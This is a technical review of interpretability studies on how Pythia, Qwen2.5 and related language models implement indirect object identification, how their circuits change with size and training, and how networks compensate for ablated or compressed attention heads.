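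### How the models find the indirect object

A model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by detecting that "John" appears twice and predicting the other name. Pythia-160M does roughly this in three steps.

Early in the network, a previous-token head (head 6 of layer 2) records at the word "went" that "John" came just before it. At the second "John", induction heads attend to "went" because it followed the first "John". The position of the second "John" then contains information about the repetition and where the name first occurred. Larger Pythia models also have duplicate-token heads, which attend directly from the second "John" to the first.

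S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") then carry this information to the end of the sentence. Their output signals to the name-mover heads which name to avoid and its position. In Pythia-160M, the S-inhibition heads are head 6 of layer 6 and heads 2 and 9 of layer 7.

With "John" inhibited, the name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" rather than to both names, and raise its score as the next word. Copy-suppression heads help by lowering the score of "John", though heads of this type in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right answer.

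To test each step, the researchers used path patching, a resampling ablation that follows one route through the network. Suppose they want to know how much an induction head $h$ matters to the S-inhibition heads $R$. They run the original prompt with all other heads fixed at their original values, give $h$ its value from the corrupted prompt, and record what the heads in $R$ now produce. In a final run on the original prompt, they set only $R$ to the recorded values. The change in the logit difference is the effect of $h$ through $R$, written here as $e(h,R)$. The score for a step is then

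$$\rho_R = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e(h,R)|}{\sum_{h \in U} |e(h,R)|}$$

where $K$ contains the heads of the expected type and $U$ all heads that could affect $R$. For the final step, $R$ is the model's output and $K$ contains the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

For example, suppose three heads of the expected type have effects of 1.5, 0.9 and −0.6 logits, and forty other heads each have an effect of either 0.02 or −0.02. The score is 3.0 out of 3.8, or 79%. With 400 such heads, it would be 3.0 out of 11.0, or 27%, even though the effects of the three main heads are the same. Since absolute values can't cancel, a larger model could score lower just because it has more heads with tiny effects.

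Across four models (160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B), the scores are generally above 50%, and those for the final step are above 70%. They also stay fairly level over training once all the types of heads have appeared. The larger models' high scores are notable because small effects accumulate in the denominator and lower the score. But the criteria for counting a head as one of the expected types are loose. A name-mover head needs a copying score of only 10%, and a head counts towards the first step if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average. A score just over 50% also means that almost half of the measured influence comes from heads that fit none of the expected types.

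### The same algorithm in different heads

These results support the claim that the models use similar algorithms, meaning similar sequences of steps performed by similar kinds of heads, but they don't show that the models share components. Even the kinds of heads differ slightly, since the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads. An experimenter who ablates those heads in Pythia-2.8B would find no counterparts in the smaller model's circuit.

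Heads can change function during training, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 starts to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stops at about 30 billion. Tigges and colleagues list it among the induction heads at the end of training. The model's main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, loses that function late in training, just as head 0 of layer 11 takes it on. Performance on the tasks stays stable through these changes.

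Circuits appear to change less in larger models. The researchers compared the nodes in each snapshot's circuit with those in earlier circuits using the Jaccard similarity (the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either), which was higher and steadier in larger models. Circuit size may explain part of this difference. If one node is replaced in a circuit of ten, the similarity drops to 9/11, or 82%, but in a circuit of a hundred it only drops to 99/101, or 98%. A larger circuit can therefore look more stable even if just as many heads change function.

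Researchers can also disagree about which heads matter in a single model. Venkatesh lists the five heads that contribute most to IOI in Pythia-160M, but only one of them, head 9 of layer 8, is in the circuit that Tigges and colleagues drew.

There is no settled rule for deciding when two models have the same circuit, a problem Trott discusses in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Requiring the same heads would make it impossible to compare models with different numbers of heads. If only the output had to match, any two models that solve a task would count as having the same circuit. Tigges and colleagues use a standard in between, which suits their question about algorithms but is less useful for predicting what an ablation will do.

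*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports ablations on indirect object identification (IOI) in a Pythia model of about one billion parameters. Removing the heads with a name-mover attention pattern raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing those heads together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, to 37.6%, and lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points, though some of that drop could be general damage, since such heads are useful for much more than IOI.

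The harmless removal of name-movers does not necessarily conflict with a final step that explains over 70% of the direct effect, because the two studies selected their heads differently. Tigges and colleagues required evidence that a head affects the answer, while an attention pattern only shows where a head attends. They also measured effects along particular routes, whereas an ordinary ablation includes the response of the rest of the network. In Pythia-160M, they found heads that normally make the right name less likely, but do so less when the name-movers are ablated. This compensation could hide the loss of a head that contributes to the answer. Two models may therefore run the same algorithm and still lose different amounts of performance when the same type of head is removed.

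### Larger models have larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in each model's circuits over all training snapshots and correlated the average with model size. The correlation is 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They interpret this to mean that more heads do the same job as models grow.

The paper doesn't state how many models it used to compute these correlations. Its plots show five sizes in the range for which it reports circuits (70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B), so the number is probably five. With so few models, only the Greater-Than correlation could pass a conventional significance test.

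The Pythia-70M point is particularly doubtful among those five for IOI. The model doesn't learn the task, so it has little performance for a circuit to preserve, yet it has the smallest IOI circuits and should help produce the positive correlation. The averages also include snapshots from before the models learned the tasks, though Tigges and colleagues describe these early circuits as generally not meaningful. An average over the later snapshots of the four models that can do IOI would be easier to interpret.

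Even if the trend is real, it concerns the number of nodes in the circuit rather than the share of the model's nodes in the circuit. Pythia-70M has 54 nodes and Pythia-2.8B has about twenty times as many, so a circuit that always took up a tenth of the nodes would grow from about 5 to about 106. This would produce a strong positive correlation with no change in how concentrated the capability is. Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to how many nodes a circuit could have. For example, Pythia-1.4B has wider layers and heads than Pythia-410M but the same number of each.

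### How far the findings carry over

Tigges and colleagues conclude that studies of small models can sometimes inform work on larger ones. This seems right for IOI in Pythia. Someone who knew only the circuit in Pythia-160M would know what kinds of heads to look for in Pythia-2.8B, except for the duplicate-token heads, but would not know which heads to pick or how many.

The choice of tasks limits how far these findings generalize. The researchers needed tasks that small models can do, and such tasks may allow few good solutions. They think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which leave room for a greater variety of algorithms, would show other trends. Large models are most interesting for the tasks that small models can't do, but those tasks have no small-model circuit to compare. The step-by-step comparison also covers only IOI, which the researchers chose because its circuit was already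 the best understood of the four.

They also studied only one model family. The Pythia models share their design and data, which makes the effects of size easier to isolate but may also make the circuits more alike than they would be across families. In the 2026 IOI ablations, removing the name-mover heads lowered accuracy by 17 points in OLMo, a model of about the same size, but raised accuracy slightly in Pythia. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* attributes the top-ranked answer to the name-movers and the margin to the S-inhibition heads. If models of similar size differ this much, the agreement within Pythia may be due in large part to the models' common design.

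Training seeds are another possible source of variation. The comparison used one training run per size, so it can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between runs. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract, describes 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed, data order or selection of data. Their output distributions differ but become more similar over training. This is encouraging, though similar outputs could still come from different circuits.

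Successor heads offer broader evidence that at least some types of head recur. Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, using a test that needs only a model's weights. It computes

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ turns a token into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first feed-forward block, $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes when it attends to that token, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. If the input is "Monday" and "Tuesday" has the highest logit among the days, the head has found the successor. Since the calculation requires no prompts, one can apply it in the same way to a model of any size.

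Gould and colleagues also examined how the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B works. It relies on features that roughly encode an item's position in its sequence, modulo 10. The feature for 2, for instance, is present for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A simple classifier trained only on numerals gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 items such as months and letters. They found similar representations in other models. They take the presence of successor heads in models of different sizes and designs as evidence for a weak form of universality, the hypothesis that different networks form the same internal representations.

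The weight-based test shows what a head would do if it attended to the right token. It doesn't measure how much a model depends on the head, and one can change without the other. In the Greater-Than circuits, Tigges and colleagues found that successor behaviour declines later in training but performance does not. They suggest that the model may by then rely on fewer heads, each with more influence on the output.

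*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. The usual methods for tracing an answer to particular heads still worked. Some of the important heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. It was harder to work out how these heads recognize the right letter. They partly use its position in the list, such as second for "B", but when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones, position explained only part of what the heads did.

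## Equal damage to retrieval heads in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

The harm from removing a capability's heads depends partly on how the rest of the network responds. Gupta and colleagues removed roughly the same amount of support for the right answer from each of six Pythia models and measured how much of the loss reached the output. On average, none of the loss reached the output in the three smaller models, while more than half did in the three larger ones.

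### How a network compensates

One of the clearest early examples of compensation comes from a study of factual recall. McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had reason to expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose part of their input. For example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses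 together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so might make it robust to losing them. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The paper found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of several sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the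 head. Because the experiments did not match the damage between models, the results don't show whether compensation grows or shrinks with size.

Some of this repair happens without any other part taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

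$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a ratio of only 1.02, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average and treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation tends to disturb the normalization most. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it matters most, the ratio was above 1 on every token with zero ablation and on 91% of tokens with resampling.

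McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) found another mechanism, copy suppression, in head 7 of layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", early parts of the model predict "love" again because it is already in the text. The head responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its score, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI, however, the name that earlier heads predict is the right one, so the head lowers the right answer's score. When a researcher ablates the name-mover heads, that prediction is weaker and the head subtracts less. This head and another of its kind account for 39% of the self-repair on IOI in GPT-2 small. Backup heads attend more to the name once the name-movers no longer copy it, and then copy it themselves.

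Tigges and colleagues found larger circuits in bigger Pythia models, so more heads could compensate for an ablation. But a small drop in output isn't enough to show compensation, because when many heads contribute to the same task, removing a few may do little harm even if the rest don't respond at all. Measuring compensation requires knowing how much the ablation removed as well as how much the output fell.

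### Separating damage from repair

Gupta and colleagues do this with an identity. Let $m$ be the logit difference on an IOI prompt and $a_i$ the direct contribution of component $i$, a head or a feed-forward block. They calculate every $a_i$ with the normalization factor from the intact run, even after the ablation. Whatever the contributions leave out of the score goes into a remainder $r$:

$$m = \sum_i a_i + r$$

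The components fall into three groups: the ablated heads $T$, the copy-suppression heads $CS$ and all others $O$. An ablation therefore changes the score by

$$\Delta m = \sum_{i\in T}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i\in CS}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i\in O}\Delta a_i + \Delta r$$

Each term has a name:

- $D = -\sum_{T}\Delta a_i$ is the direct contribution removed. If the ablation sets the heads to zero, $D$ is simply what they contributed in the intact model.
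- $R = \sum_{CS}\Delta a_i$ is released suppression. If the copy-suppression heads contribute −1.1 logits before the ablation and −0.5 after it, $R$ is 0.6.
- $B = \sum_{O}\Delta a_i$ is the backup response of all the other heads and feed-forward blocks.
- $N = \Delta r$ is the effect of the change in final normalization.

The harm at the output is $H = -\Delta m$, and substituting the four terms gives

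$$H = D - R - B - N$$

In one experiment on Pythia-410M, the ablated heads had contributed 0.797 logits. The model recovered 0.583 through released suppression, 0.161 through the backup response and 0.120 through normalization. The harm was −0.067, so the model favored the right name slightly more after the ablation than before.

The identity holds by definition, so no experiment could contradict it, but the size of each term can differ between models. $B$ is a net figure. After an ablation, some components may do more, while others may do worse because they relied on the missing heads, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. A small $B$ could therefore mean that little happened or that gains and losses cancelled out.

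A benchmark or an ordinary ablation measures only $H$, so two models can show the same change in output after very unequal damage. Suppose that the heads removed from a small model contributed 2.0 logits and the rest of the network restores 1.5, while the heads removed from a large model contributed 0.7 and the rest restores 0.2. Both models lose 0.5 logits at the output, so the size contrast is zero, even though the small model lost almost three times as much direct support for the answer. Damage and harm can differ this much in practice. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

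### Why ten heads are not the same dose

The ablated heads are retrieval heads, which broadly correspond to the name-movers in the IOI circuit. On each prompt, a head gets half a point if it attends most strongly from the end of the sentence to the correct name and the model's top prediction is that name. It gets another half point if it attends most strongly from the second mention of the repeated name to the first. The threshold is low enough that a head can count as a retrieval head even if it only detects repetition. Gupta and colleagues then rank the heads by their direct contribution to the correct answer, which should put heads that copy the name near the top.

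The ten top-ranked heads contribute far more in some models than in others, so removing ten from each does unequal damage. Dividing the harm by the damage doesn't correct for this, because a model can compensate only up to a limit. In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads normally lower the right answer's margin by about 1.1 logits, so the model can recover about that much if they stop. Removing ten retrieval heads already uses up nearly all of that compensation.

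Pythia-410M repaired about 110% of a 0.5-logit loss but about 80% of the larger loss from ablating ten heads. Pythia-12B repaired 24% of a 0.5-logit loss and 29% of the loss from ablating ten heads. The difference between the two models is therefore bigger at equal damage than at an equal number of ablated heads.

Gupta and colleagues matched the damage in two ways. For the comparison at 0.5 logits, they zeroed increasing numbers of the ranked heads on 1,000 prompts and interpolated between the nearest measurements. They measured every number of heads in Pythia-410M and 1B, but skipped from one head to ten in the four larger models. Since ten heads contribute at least 1.3 logits in every model, the 0.5-logit results for those four models rely on linear interpolation across a range with hardly any measurements.

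The other method avoids this problem by using the same 1,000 prompts to design an ablation for each model that would remove about 0.86 logits. When removing whole heads did not get close enough to this target, the researchers scaled down the output of the last head on the list. They then applied these ablations, unchanged, to 2,000 new prompts. The contribution removed ranged from 0.756 to 0.888 logits, and only Pythia-1.4B missed the target by more than 10%.

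### What reached the output

When the ablation removes a contribution of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M scores about 0.05 logits higher than it does without the ablation. Pythia-12B scores about 0.38 logits lower, which is roughly three quarters of the removed contribution. Released suppression offsets about 73% of the removed contribution in the smaller model and a little over 10% in the larger one.

The full breakdown for all six sizes comes from the experiment on new prompts. Values are averages in logits, and the last column is the average harm divided by the average contribution removed.

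| Pythia model | Removed ($D$) | Released suppression ($R$) | Other heads | Feed-forward blocks | Normalization ($N$) | Harm ($H$) | Harm / damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | −0.08 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −0.28 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | −0.04 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 0.54 |
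| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 0.68 |

The change looks more like a step than a gradual decline in repair. Up to 1.4 billion parameters, the models repair all the damage or slightly overcompensate. From 2.8 billion upwards, 54% to 68% of the damage remains, with almost no difference between the 6.9B and 12B models. The step coincides with a jump in the number of attention heads, from 384 in Pythia-1.4B to 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B. We can't tell from these six models whether the step is related to parameters, heads or some other aspect of their design.

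The smaller models also differ in how they compensate. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair comes from released suppression. In 1B and 1.4B, it comes almost entirely from other attention heads, and released suppression is negligible. Repair drops between 1.4B and 2.8B entirely because the net response of these other heads falls from 0.754 to 0.093 logits. Released suppression and the contributions of the feed-forward blocks and normalization are all higher in 2.8B than in 1.4B.

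Normalization matters less here than one might expect with zero ablation. Without normalization, Pythia-410M would have lost 0.053 logits instead of gaining 0.067, and that loss is only 7% of the damage.

The 95% intervals for this experiment are narrow compared with the difference between the smaller and larger models. Gupta and colleagues calculated them by resampling the prompts in 30 groups, one for each sentence template. They point out that the intervals cover variation between prompts, not between independently trained models. There is only one model of each size, so with another training seed the step might occur at a different model size, or Pythia-1B might have less effective backup heads.

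### Preventing the response

If large models had lost their backup heads, stopping those heads from responding would make no difference. To test this, the researchers chose the smallest set of heads that produced 90% of the positive attention response on the first 1,000 prompts. They then repeated the ablation on the new prompts, but fixed these heads' outputs at the position where the model gives its answer to their values from the intact run. In another condition, they also fixed the outputs of the copy-suppression heads. The table shows the harm in logits.

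| Pythia model | Backup heads held | Harm, free response | Harm, backup held | Harm, backup and suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Holding the backup heads increases the harm in every model, and none of the six intervals for the increase includes zero. The increase is 0.10 logits in 1B, 0.84 in 2.8B and 0.30 in 12B, with no clear trend across sizes. In 1.4B, holding the heads also changed the damage itself, to 0.707 logits, so that row is not quite comparable. The larger models therefore have more backup heads that protect the answer. In that sense the expectation of greater redundancy is right, but these heads produce little net repair.

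In Pythia-12B, for instance, the net response of the attention heads is only 0.07 logits, although preventing the selected heads from responding causes a loss of 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that oppose one another, but they have not tested this. The results for Pythia-2.8B are consistent with some downstream damage. With both groups held fixed, that model loses 1.770 logits, twice the contribution removed, so other parts of the network must be adding to the loss. Large models may therefore compensate less than small ones, or compensate about as much but suffer more downstream damage. The net figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

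In Pythia-1B, one form of compensation can conceal another. A single head provides almost all of the model's positive attention response, yet holding that head fixed raises the harm by only 0.10 logits. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well adds another 0.94. Presumably the backup head normally restores the signal for the right name, so the suppression heads keep suppressing it, and they suppress it less when the backup head can't respond. If so, Pythia-1B does have suppression to release, despite the value of −0.045 for released suppression in the first table.

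The researchers also removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other part of the model still received it. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed the answer less, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads hardly responded, so in Pythia they seem to react to wider changes in the network. In contrast, McDougall and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 small's weights that its name-movers influence backup heads directly.

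### The overshoot explanation

In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 25% of the final logit difference, compared with about 5% in 12B. Gupta and colleagues propose that small models first favour the right answer too strongly and then correct themselves with late suppression, which is available for release when something damages the retrieval heads. They tracked how the answer forms using the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and conversion into logits to the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller models, the average preference for the right name rises above its final value and then falls, while in 6.9B and 12B it is highest at the end.

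Training snapshots of four of the models give some support for this, since overshoot and suppression broadly develop together. But nobody has intervened during training to see whether one causes the other. The overshoot also depends on how one measures the answer, and it disappears from the averages if one compares the right name with the mean of the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name.

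Even if the explanation is correct, it can't account for most of the difference between model sizes in the matched experiment. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B both overshoot, but Pythia-2.8B keeps 54% of the damage, while Pythia-1.4B recovers with almost no released suppression. The explanation is about suppression, but the difference between these two models comes from the other attention heads.

### Do copy-suppression heads help or hurt?

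The account of released suppression seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia on IOI. They report that both names already have high scores when these heads act, and that the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the heads lower the right answer's margin, as they do in GPT-2 small. Both studies include Pythia models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so a difference in model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

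The way Tigges and colleagues selected heads probably explains much of their finding that copy-suppression heads help. They kept a head only if it scored above 10% on a test of copy suppression and if ablating it lowered the logit difference. Ablating a head that works against the right answer would raise the logit difference, so their criteria excluded such heads. They also mention a separate class of negative name-movers, which may include some of the harmful heads.

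Gupta and colleagues instead adapted two tests from McDougall and colleagues that use only the model's weights. One tests whether a head lowers the score of the token it attends to, and the other tests whether it attends to the token that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, the attended token is among the ten that head 7 of layer 10 suppresses most for 85% of the vocabulary, and the head attends most strongly to the predicted token for 96% of it. For their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues took the two highest-scoring heads in each Pythia model, regardless of what those heads do on IOI. This selection does not predetermine the sign of the effect, but the choice of two heads is arbitrary. In Pythia-410M, only one of the two reaches the threshold of 0.5 that they use elsewhere.

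The number of prompts also differs. Tigges and colleagues used 70 and report that larger sets gave no significantly better results, while the later study used 1,000 and 2,000. The two groups also ablated differently, but replacing a head's output with its output on a prompt with the names swapped should enlarge the head's effect on the logit difference rather than reverse it. Most likely, both kinds of head exist in Pythia and each group mostly studied one of them. Measuring the contribution of both sets of heads on the same prompts would test this.

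The dispute affects the explanation of the repair more than the total amount of repair. Moving a head from the copy-suppression group to the backup group changes $R$ and $B$ but not their sum. The damage and the harm also stay the same as long as the same heads are ablated.

### Quantization, pruning and another model family

Gupta and colleagues repeated the accounting with two methods for compressing models. One of them, quantization, stores weights with fewer bits. They rounded the attention weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit integers and chose how many heads to quantize in each model to remove about 0.5 logits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose unevenly from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B. Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B never lost 0.5 logits, even with 40 and 170 heads quantized, so they are not properly matched with the other models.

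The difference between the smallest and largest models is smaller under quantization than under ablation, mainly because Pythia-410M repaired all of the damage from zeroed heads but less than half of the damage from quantized ones. According to the paper's abstract, compression can be "nearly harmless in small models" but damaging in large ones. The ablation results fit that description better than the quantization results do.

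The researchers pruned the models by zeroing half of the attention heads with random masks (lists of heads to remove). They compared ordinary masks with unlucky ones that included many of the ten top-ranked retrieval heads, which they found by searching up to 200,000 random draws and keeping three. The average repair with unlucky masks was positive at every size and declined as the models grew, while with ordinary masks it stayed around zero and had no consistent trend. The researchers did not match the amount of damage between models in either case, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

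They also tested OPT, a family of models from Meta, at four sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At a removed contribution of 0.5 logits, released suppression offset less of the damage in each larger model. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model the offset was slightly negative, so the suppression heads added to the loss. This replicates the trend in suppression but not the main result, because the comparison leaves out the backup response and normalization. They measured total harm in OPT using quantization, and the share of damage reaching the output rose from 0.41 in the smallest model to 0.98 in the largest.

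In both compression experiments the researchers left the copy-suppression heads intact, and in the quantization experiment they left every other part of the model intact too. Compression for practical use normally alters most of a model, including the parts that compensate for damage. The smaller Pythia models tolerate damage because of those parts, so their advantage over the larger models might shrink if compression damaged those parts too.

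## Size against architecture: the same head ablations in Pythia and Qwen2.5

All Pythia models use the same kind of attention, so comparing them can't show how much a model's design matters relative to its size. Venkatesh ran the same head ablations on three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5, which uses a newer kind called grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads had to be removed before a model lost 80% of its performance on a task. The counts were lower for Qwen2.5 on all three tasks, and Venkatesh concludes that architecture matters more than size. However, part of the gap arises because the two families differ in what counts as one head.

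### How grouped-query attention shares keys and values

At every position in the text, an attention head works with three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions to set how strongly it attends to each, and then outputs a weighted average of their values. In standard multi-head attention, each of the $h$ heads in a layer has its own queries, keys and values:

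$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_i$$

Here $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the vectors of head $i$ for all positions, $d$ is the length of one query, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.

While it generates text, a model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting $r$ neighbouring heads use the same ones:

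$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

Here $n_{kv}$ is the number of key-value heads, and the brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so the group size $r$ is 7 and query heads 0 to 6 all read from the first key-value head. The group size is also 7 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Heads in a group can attend to different positions, but they copy from the same values.

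Setting the values of one key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B to zero makes all seven query heads in its group output zero, because they all average over those values. The same operation in Pythia ablates only one head. A researcher can still ablate a single query head in Qwen2.5 by zeroing that head's output after it has averaged the values.

Venkatesh seems to have zeroed the shared values. The appendix explains that ablating one key-value head removes a whole group of neighbouring query heads, and the five top-ranked heads for IOI in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to one group. They are heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in the 0.5B model, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in 1.5B, and heads 1 to 5 of layer 0 in 7B. If each ablation removed a whole group, the heads in it would get the same score and so rank together.

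### Indirect object identification

Venkatesh scored each head by removing it and measuring how far the logit difference fell on 20 sentences, then removed heads starting with the highest-scoring and measured the damage on 500 sentences. The last two columns of the table give the counts in query heads, converted using the group sizes above.

| Model | Clean logit difference | Top head's layer | Heads to 80% damage | Query heads silenced | Share of query heads |
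|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 23 | 1 | 7 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.9% |

Venkatesh counts each group of query heads in Qwen2.5 as one head, and by that count every Qwen2.5 model depends on a single head. However, each Qwen2.5 ablation silences more query heads than any of the Pythia ablations. This doesn't show that Pythia's circuits are more concentrated. Removing one group does more than 80% damage in all three Qwen2.5 models (175% in 1.5B, which then strongly prefers the wrong name), but removing only one or two of the group's query heads might have been enough. Ablating the query heads one at a time would settle the question.

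The ranking is rough. In the three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, the top head scores 0.772, 1.860 and 0.948 logits on the 20 sentences, but removing it lowers the clean scores by 0.535, 2.398 and 0.709. The effects of Pythia's heads are much smaller (the largest is 0.250), so errors of that size could easily put them in the wrong order, which raises the count.

Pythia-1.4B has a clean logit difference of 0.41 here and 4.21 in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, and Pythia-6.9B has 0.55 against 3.95. Venkatesh does not discuss why the scores are so low, but the use of a different dataset may be part of the reason. For Pythia-1.4B, 80% damage means losing about 0.33 logits in Venkatesh's study and would mean losing about 3.4 in the other. One can compare model sizes within either study, but pooling the magnitudes across the two would make no sense.

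### Induction

For the induction task, Venkatesh built 200 sequences of random tokens in which a pair "A B" appears once and "A" appears again at the end. Venkatesh then measured the model's loss in predicting "B". The advantage in the table is the loss from random guessing minus the model's loss.

| Model | Advantage over guessing | Heads to 80% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −7.7 | more than 20 |
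| Pythia-1.4B | 5.8 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5.6 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.5 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 6 |

Pythia-160M does far worse than guessing on this test, so it has no performance for ablation to destroy and can't be part of a size trend. Between the two remaining Pythia models, the count rises from 22 to 28, while the share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. If the induction ablations in Qwen2.5 also removed whole groups, they silenced up to 14, 36 and 42 query heads, and the gap between the families could close or reverse.

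Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, got very different counts from a similar test scored by accuracy. Removing two heads from Pythia-160M lowered accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%, so that model does have working induction heads. In Pythia-410M, it took eleven heads to bring accuracy from 3.7% to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing three heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, a 94% drop, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed twice as many heads for an 80% drop. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. When a model is right on only 4% of the sequences, a small decrease in the probability of "B" relative to other tokens can bring accuracy close to zero without changing the loss much.

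### Which facts to test

The factual-recall experiment shows most clearly how a trend with size can depend on the test items. Venkatesh wrote 493 prompts with one-token answers, such as "The capital of France is", and removed heads until accuracy fell by 80%. He tested each model twice, once on all the prompts it answered correctly before ablation and once on only those that all three models in its family answered correctly.

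| Model | Facts it knows | Heads, facts it knows | Shared facts | Heads, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 84 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 84 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 84 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 1 | 230 | 1 |

On the facts each model can recall, Pythia's count falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as size increases, and recall seems to become much more concentrated. On the shared facts, the count falls from 135 to 50, then rises to 93. The two sets of facts are almost the same for Pythia-160M, but the shared facts are less than a quarter of those Pythia-6.9B can recall.

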